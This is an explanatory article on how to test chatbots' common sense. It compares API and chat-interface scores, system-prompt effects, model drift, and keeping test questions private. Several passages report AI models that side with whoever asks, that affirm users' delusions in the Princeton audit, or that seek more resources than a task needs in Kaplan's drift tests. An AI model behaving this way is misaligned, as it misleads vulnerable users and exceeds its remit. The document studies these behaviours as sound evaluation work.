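The name in the menu doesn't always identify the model that answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, starting in March 2026, paid users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that wasn't in the menu. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch models during an emotional conversation, choosing separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but that question is a new message, so a different model could answer it.

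Users can control some of the routing. The Decoder described a setting in ChatGPT that let the system switch to a slower reasoning model for harder questions. The API may not offer the same feature. Willison noted that GPT-5.1 Auto, which decided when to switch in ChatGPT, wasn't available through the API.

System prompts are only partly public. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version for each current Claude model. The company uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and unpublished versions in other chats. Its updates to these prompts don't apply to the API.

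### The Stanford audit

Wang, Baumann and colleagues measured the combined effect of these layers in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). They sent identical prompts to chatbots' web interfaces and to the matching models through the API. The Stanford team tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on questions from nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The others cover subjects such as science, mathematics and social bias.

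The researchers ran every question five times by each route between March and May 2026. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the question to them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to explain a difference between the routes. They turned off memory and other personalisation, and turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so by both routes they told Gemini not to use it.

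Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems scored lower on average through the interface, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Much of the gap came from a test of whether a model sides with whichever person in a dispute is asking. API scores on that test were about 12 points higher, while the average gap on the other eight benchmarks was about 2.3 points.

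The results on the two commonsense benchmarks varied widely.

| System | WinoGrande, API | WinoGrande, interface | HellaSwag, API | HellaSwag, interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 94.4% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 94.0% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.4% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
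| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 97.0% | 92.0% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 97.3% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 96.3% |

The 19-point gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande is the most striking, but its size is uncertain. The standard error across the five runs was 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 33 points. The gap therefore typically varied by about 11 points from run to run, whereas chance differences in individual answers would produce only about 3. Some of the runs probably differed from the others in some way, and a different model may have answered. The switch to GPT-5.4 mini can't explain this, because OpenAI introduced it ten days after these runs.

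The order of the systems changed too. Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the API and interface scores for each benchmark, and the average was 0.52. At that level, a system that beats another through the API will also beat it through the interface about two times in three. On WinoGrande, the two ChatGPT systems were in the middle of the API ranking but at the bottom of the interface ranking.

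Some of this reshuffling is chance, since even two sets of API runs wouldn't produce identical rankings. The correlation was only 0.11 on a benchmark where the API and interface scores all fell between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on one where they ranged from 12% to 63%. An API ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which chatbot is better only when the models' scores are far apart.

Wang and colleagues also write that switching from the API to the interface can lower performance as much as going back one model version. This comparison is weak because the newer of the two versions they compared, GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off, scored 1.3 points lower on average than the older one, GPT 5.3 Instant.

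### Trying to reproduce the interface through the API

If the system prompt caused the gap, adding the prompt to the API requests should close the gap. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using publicly circulating copies of the prompts. They report that the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the results they publish for each system and benchmark gives 3.8 and 4.2 points instead, but the gap doesn't close by this measure either.

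The copied prompts changed individual results, sometimes moving them further from ChatGPT's. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on HellaSwag in ChatGPT and 88.3% through the API, but adding the copied prompt lowered its API score to 63.0%. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. Adding a leaked prompt to an API request doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as it does in the product.

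Changing the settings didn't reproduce the interface's results either. Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of the replies and the amount of reasoning for four models on two benchmarks, and only one of the 16 comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy. The experiment left out WinoGrande, so it can't rule out shorter reasoning as a cause of the 19-point gap there. But in their API runs with reasoning turned off, GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4% on WinoGrande, about 10 points above the interface, so less reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

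The audit's main limitation is that the chat interface and the API may not have used the same model. Companies don't reveal exactly which version answers in the chat interface, so Wang and colleagues matched each system to the closest model in the API. Part of the gap could therefore come from a difference between models rather than from the layers around them. This matters a great deal for attributing the gap to the system prompt or the filters, but little for choosing a chatbot, since users need to know how the product performs whatever the cause.

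### The car wash with different instructions

Two small studies of the car-wash question show how much instructions alone can change a model's answer. In one, Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a short system prompt telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result (STAR), a template people use to prepare for job interviews. The model recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 without a system prompt. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

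For the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model was right in all 100 runs. Jo then tested the same template inside the system prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. This prompt, more than 60 lines long, told the model to play a job candidate, to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. The model got 0 of 20 right with one candidate's profile in the prompt and 6 of 20 with another's.

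Jo argues that the longer prompt made the model answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, one reply began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing the instructions that encouraged an early answer. The follow-up also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it can't show whether the long prompt did worse than none.

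The samples are large enough to show a real drop. Even six out of 20 fits only a true rate of about 15% to 52%, far below the result for the short prompt. But both studies tested a single question on a single family of models, so they can't show how often instructions have such large effects.

Jo's two studies show how a claim about a product can go wrong. Jo began the first study after InterviewMate answered "drive" while the models answered "walk", and presented the results as support for the product's design. In the follow-up, Jo withdrew that conclusion because InterviewMate's real prompt was very different from the short one used in the first study.

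Small additions to a prompt can affect performance in larger products too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added to its programming assistant in April 2026, which limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

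A bug in the same product had also been deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. Someone chatting with it could easily have blamed the model. Neither problem affected the API, so a tester who used only the API would have missed both.

### What each kind of test is evidence about

A test through the interface is evidence about the product on that plan and with those settings, while a test through the API is about the model in the configuration the tester used. Even the API doesn't give access to the model alone, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a Princeton audit of chatbots, notes that researchers who use it may not know the model's underlying configuration.

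If a model objects to 90 out of 100 absurd statements through the API, that doesn't show that users of the chatbot will see objections 90% of the time.

A tester can learn more about the model from a chatbot's successes than from its failures. If a chatbot with its tools turned off explains why a fish couldn't have eaten the cat, some model in the product almost certainly produced that reasoning. A failure to object, though, could come from the model or any of the layers around it.

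Whether to test through the interface or the API depends on who will use the result. An employer choosing a chatbot for its staff should test it through the interface. A company building its own assistant through the API should test the model with the company's full system prompt, because the model may answer very differently with a shorter one. A researcher studying what a model can do should use the API and try several configurations.

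### How to test a chat interface

The 150 pairs of statements about unlikely events, including some with goldfish and pythons, would work for testing the chatbot people use, once the judges have removed the unsuitable pairs.

1. Record the date, the app or website, the subscription plan, the model name on the screen and the reasoning level. "ChatGPT" is not specific enough. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, free accounts used GPT-6 Luna in the Chat tab, while Plus accounts used GPT-6 Sol. The "Pro" reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra, and the Work and Codex tabs had their own models.
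2. Use a new account if possible, and turn off memory, chat history and custom instructions.
3. Turn off web search and other tools. If this isn't possible, add the same instruction not to use them to every message by both routes.
4. Start a new chat for each statement, select the model again and enter exactly the same text each time. Wang and colleagues found that one interface turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so they had their software type the text instead.
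5. Send the same statements through the API at about the same time, using the closest available model and no system prompt. If the company publishes its system prompt, add a second set of API runs that includes it.
6. Repeat each statement several times by each route, and save the complete replies, including refusals and error messages.
7. Remove the formatting, mix the replies together and score them with the same rubric, without telling the raters which route each came from. Formatting can confuse a scoring program as well. Jo's had trouble with bold type until Jo removed it.

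Opening a new chat doesn't clear a chatbot's memory. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova et al., 2026), 15 people gave personality questionnaires to chatbots they had been using for more than six months, with each questionnaire in a separate chat. Using people's own accounts made sense because the researchers wanted to know whether the answers reflected the user, but in a test of common sense, it would give each tester a slightly different chatbot.

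Suppose the tests give these invented results.

| Route | Objects to absurd statements | Objects to possible statements | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | 60% | 5% | 0.55 |
| API, no system prompt | 85% | 10% | 0.75 |
| API, published system prompt | 70% | 6% | 0.64 |

The product's selectivity is 0.20 lower than that of the model with no system prompt. Adding the published prompt lowers the model's selectivity by 0.11, so the prompt could account for about half of the difference, assuming the interface uses the published version. The rest could come from another layer of the product, or the product may run on a different model.

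A test with 100 pairs would clearly show a 25-point gap in objections to absurd statements. Measuring a gap as small as the audit's 3.4-point average would take about 500 absurd statements, even if the two routes gave different results on only 15% of them.

Interface tests are also slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 messages every three hours to avoid overloading the sites or triggering their bot defences. At that rate, testing 100 pairs five times would take about 20 hours. A site's terms may also restrict automated use, so a tester should check them first or type the messages by hand.

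Turning off memory and tools makes the comparison with the API fairer, but it also makes the product less like the one most people use. Web search might help a chatbot check an odd claim, while a stored memory that the user enjoys tall stories might make it more likely to play along. To learn what ordinary users will see, a tester should repeat the interface test with the default settings and report both results.

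## Repeating a test after the system has changed

Both sets of results describe the product as it was when the tester tried it. Companies keep changing their products, often without changing the name, and researchers call the resulting change in behaviour drift. Repeating a test can also give a different result by chance, or because its questions have become well known.

Four kinds of change can get in the way of a repeat.

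| Change | What happens | What a tester can still do |
|---|---|---|
| New model, old name | The company replaces the model behind the product or API name | Test the old model too, if the company still offers it under a dated name |
| New instructions or filters | The model stays the same, but the layers around it change | Compare the product with the API, which may lack those layers |
| Learning from users | The company trains the model on conversations, perhaps including the tester's | Use statements that nobody has typed into the product |
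| Withdrawal | The company takes the system offline | Use saved transcripts, or run the model if the company has released it |

### BlenderBot 3 and its successor

Shuster and colleagues always meant to change BlenderBot 3, which they described as an agent that "continually learns". They explained in a footnote that they would train it in successive large batches rather than after every conversation. Two people who typed the same message an hour apart would therefore have reached the same model, although its stored memories of each user could still have led to different replies.

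*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, a new version of BlenderBot 3 trained on conversations that users had agreed to share between August and November 2022. A separate model, trained on feedback from users and paid raters, labelled the chatbot's replies as good or bad. Training then made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. Raters judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

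Xu and colleagues also tested both models with the public, at the web address where people had been using BlenderBot 3. Someone who came back to repeat the test about the fish and the cat could have been given either model. Even the original model now had a new safety filter, which could replace a reply that the old filter would have let through.

It is unclear whether BlenderBot 3x had more common sense than its predecessor. The label closest to a measure of common sense was "nonsensical", which raters applied to 2.5% of its replies, down from 4.6% for the older model. Users of the public site applied the label slightly more often to the new model (0.52%, compared with 0.38%), but they rated so few replies that the difference could easily be due to chance.

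A change in who uses a chatbot can also be mistaken for drift. Raters judged 85.5% of BlenderBot 3's replies good in ordinary conversations, but only 77.2% in adversarial ones, in which the filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. If that share had doubled, the overall rate of good replies would have fallen by about two points without any change to the model. Using the same inputs in each test avoids this problem.

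### What became of the two demos

LaMDA's dog demo was available for less than nine months. Google had called AI Test Kitchen's contents a "rotating set of experimental demos". On 10 May 2023, Yim and Manickavasagam (2023) announced in *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM* that the app would offer a text-to-music tool. 9to5Google reported that the app dropped the earlier demos at the same time, and that Google seemed to have scrapped its plans for a second season of them.

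Google's chatbot Bard ran on LaMDA when it opened in March 2023, but Google later moved it to newer models and renamed it Gemini. Telling Gemini about a talking dog today would test a different model in a different product.

It is less clear whether BlenderBot 3's demo has been withdrawn. Shuster and colleagues' project page still linked to a "live demo" in December 2024, but the demo may not have been working. Withdrawal would matter less here because Meta released the model. But running the model today wouldn't fully recreate the demo, because the demo searched the internet and the same search may now return different pages.

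### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half the numbers were prime, so guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the argument over this result applies to any repeated test.

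The first version of the paper used only the 500 primes and reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the right answer was therefore always yes. When they tested 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test made up only of primes, a model that switches from always saying yes to always saying no drops from 100% to 0%, even if it could never tell primes from composites.

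Chen and colleagues then added the composites. Combining the figures from both versions of the paper gives a rough estimate of how GPT-4 did on primes and on composites.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes called prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites called prime (estimated) | 29.6% | 0.2% |
| Selectivity | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version's selectivity of 0.68 means that it didn't just give the same answer every time. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were "equally awful", but they tested different composites from Chen and colleagues. They left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise composites with a small factor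 but not the harder ones.

The fall in selectivity to 0.02 is a real change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 lost an ability. The June version stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt still asked for it. On the 500 primes, its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. A model that answers immediately may give a default answer, and a different prompt might have brought the reasoning back.

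Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's capabilities should stay much the same between updates, because they come mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Companies regularly adjust behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. Stable capabilities are a sensible starting assumption for a small update, but the assumption fails if the company has put a different model behind the old name. Users often can't tell which has happened.

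It is easy to mistake a change in a chatbot's behaviour for a loss of common sense. If a company tells its chatbot to be more agreeable, the chatbot may stop objecting when a user says a goldfish ate a cat. Before reporting a lost ability, a tester should ask both versions directly whether a goldfish could eat a cat, using several wordings. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can only report that the behaviour changed.

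Scoring can also make a change in output format look like a loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, the share of answers that passed a website's automatic tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the time and the March version still passed 52%.

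Before the study came out, some people had complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. But he also objected to the lack of release notes, which left users little chance of finding out what had changed.

### A reversal within two months

More recently, a Princeton-led team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al.). They used 14 opening messages to test ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the chat interface and the API. Another language model simulated a user with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for negative behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as pushing back.

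The API and the chat interface gave different results, even though OpenAI offered these API models for evaluating the chat versions. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the chat interface, but the gap was smaller.

Kirgis and colleagues then compared their API results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run of the same 14 openings. ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and about ten times as much positive as negative in October. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations.

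Each run had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The August run came from an earlier project, so a difference in procedure might have contributed. However, ChatGPT-4o's API results were about the same in both months, which counts against that explanation.

Kirgis and colleagues write that the version had stayed the same, but their evidence does not establish this. The API name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", and a company can point a name like that to a newer model at any time. A dated model name, where one exists, is better for a test that someone may want to repeat.

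The audit measured how far chatbots reinforce delusions, so it says nothing directly about common sense.

### Telling drift from chance

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester needs to run the unchanged system at least twice and see how often its answers change. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between the March and June versions, 27% of its answers changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance can't explain most of the difference between versions.

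Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, turns this idea into a full procedure:

1. Ask the unchanged model every question twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any gap shows the size of the noise.
2. After the change, ask the same questions again and compare the answers question by question.
3. Work out the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison.
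4. If the test finds no drift, report how large a change it could have missed.

Kaplan repeated a test on two small open models, looking for tendencies such as seeking more resources than a task needs. With 30 questions in six wordings each, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points. The smallest detectable drift was also about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, but 8 to 11 points for a less consistent one. Detecting a drift half as large would take four times as many questions.

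The same unmodified model's score also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Two runs on one afternoon may therefore underestimate the normal variation, and spreading the runs over several days is safer.

Kaplan deliberately caused the drift by training the models on harmful advice, so these figures don't show how much commercial chatbots drift or how well a common-sense test would detect it. The procedure should still work for common sense. Suppose a tester sends 100 absurd statements to a chatbot twice in one week, then again three months later, with these invented results.

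| | Same week | Three months later, Chatbot A | Three months later, Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objected only the first time | 4 | 18 | 10 |
| Objected only the second time | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Change in objection rate | −1 point | −14 points | −1 point |
| Statements with a different result | 7% | 22% | 19% |

For simplicity, both chatbots have the same results in the first week. The standard error of the change is

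√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

where b is the number of statements the chatbot objected to only the first time, c is the number it objected to only the second time, and n is the number of statements. For the two runs in the same week, this gives 2.6 points, so the smallest detectable drift is about 7 points. Chatbot A's fall of 14 points has a 95% interval of about 5 to 23 points, which is good evidence of drift.

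Chatbot B objected at almost the same rate as before, but it responded differently to 19% of the statements, compared with 7% when nothing had changed. It has probably drifted too, with the gains and losses cancelling out. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on a medical exam, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points although 27.9% of its answers changed.

The tester should also repeat the unusual but possible statements, to find out whether Chatbot A has become less selective or just objects less to everything.

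The scoring has to stay the same too. Kaplan notes that a grader's biases cancel out only if they are the same before and after the change. A tester who uses a language model as a grader should save the old replies and have the same version of the grader score them again alongside the new ones. The tester can also run an open model with fixed weights and settings through the whole test each time. A large shift in that model's score would point to a change in the test.

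### When a probe becomes famous

Publicity can make a probe unreliable, as it did with the car-wash question, because a model may get the answer from its training data or search results.

Suppose a model with the relevant common sense passes a new probe 95% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely from the model with common sense. If publicity about the probe raises the other model's pass rate to 70%, that ratio falls to about 1.4, and a pass becomes much weaker evidence of common sense.

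A probe can reach the training data without going viral. Xu and colleagues released more than 353,000 conversations from BlenderBot 3's demo for other researchers to use. If Richardson and Heck left the sharing option on, their line about the fish and the cat could be in that data. Users could also mark a reply as nonsensical, and feedback like this helped train the model that labelled replies for BlenderBot 3x. A tester who reported a bad reply might therefore have helped fix that mistake.

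The remedy is to keep some variants unpublished. A tester could write 200 pairs of statements, choose 100 at random to publish and keep the rest private. Choosing at random helps make the two sets about equally difficult.

| Invented results | Selectivity before publication | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Published pairs | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Private pairs | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Most of the improvement on the published pairs probably occurred because those pairs were public. If selectivity had risen to about 0.85 on both sets, a real improvement in the system would be the better explanation.

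Some private variants should reverse the correct answer to a published question, as the gift-card errand does for the car wash question, to catch a model that has memorised the published answer. Changing only the distance wouldn't catch it, because the correct answer would stay the same.

Private questions don't stay private forever, because the tester has to send them to the company's system. Testers can reduce this risk by turning off any option that lets the company train on conversations and by replacing questions after a few uses. They can also use recent material. To test coding, Chen and colleagues chose 50 problems whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, because a model might have seen the answers to older ones.

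The tester should publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that readers can check them. To prove that the questions haven't changed, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the file at the start. The hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one word would produce a different code.

### What to record

Whoever repeats the test may have only the first tester's notes to work from, especially if the company has withdrawn the system.

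| Record | Why it matters for a repeat |
|---|---|
| The date and time of each conversation | Someone can match the result to a later announcement of an update |
| The exact model name, including any date or version number | A name such as "latest" can refer to different models |
| Whether the test used the interface or the API, and on which plan | The layers around the model may differ |
| The system prompt, if known, and any custom instructions | A change in either can look like a change in the model |
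| The settings for reasoning, randomness, memory and tools | Each can change the replies |
| The full transcript, including the user's messages and any errors | Others can rescore it and reuse the same inputs |
| Every attempt, including those that went well | Readers can calculate a rate and its margin of error |
| The scoring instructions, and the version of any automatic grader | A new grader can create false drift |

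The reasoning setting is easy to overlook, and someone who repeats a test without knowing the original setting could mistake the effect of a different one for drift. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on good advice. On the test of resource-seeking, the two differed by 30 points with reasoning off but by only about 1 point with reasoning on, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

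Anyone can send Richardson and Heck's printed messages to a current chatbot. But without dates, a reader can't match the conversations with BlenderBot 3 to a particular version of its safety filter.
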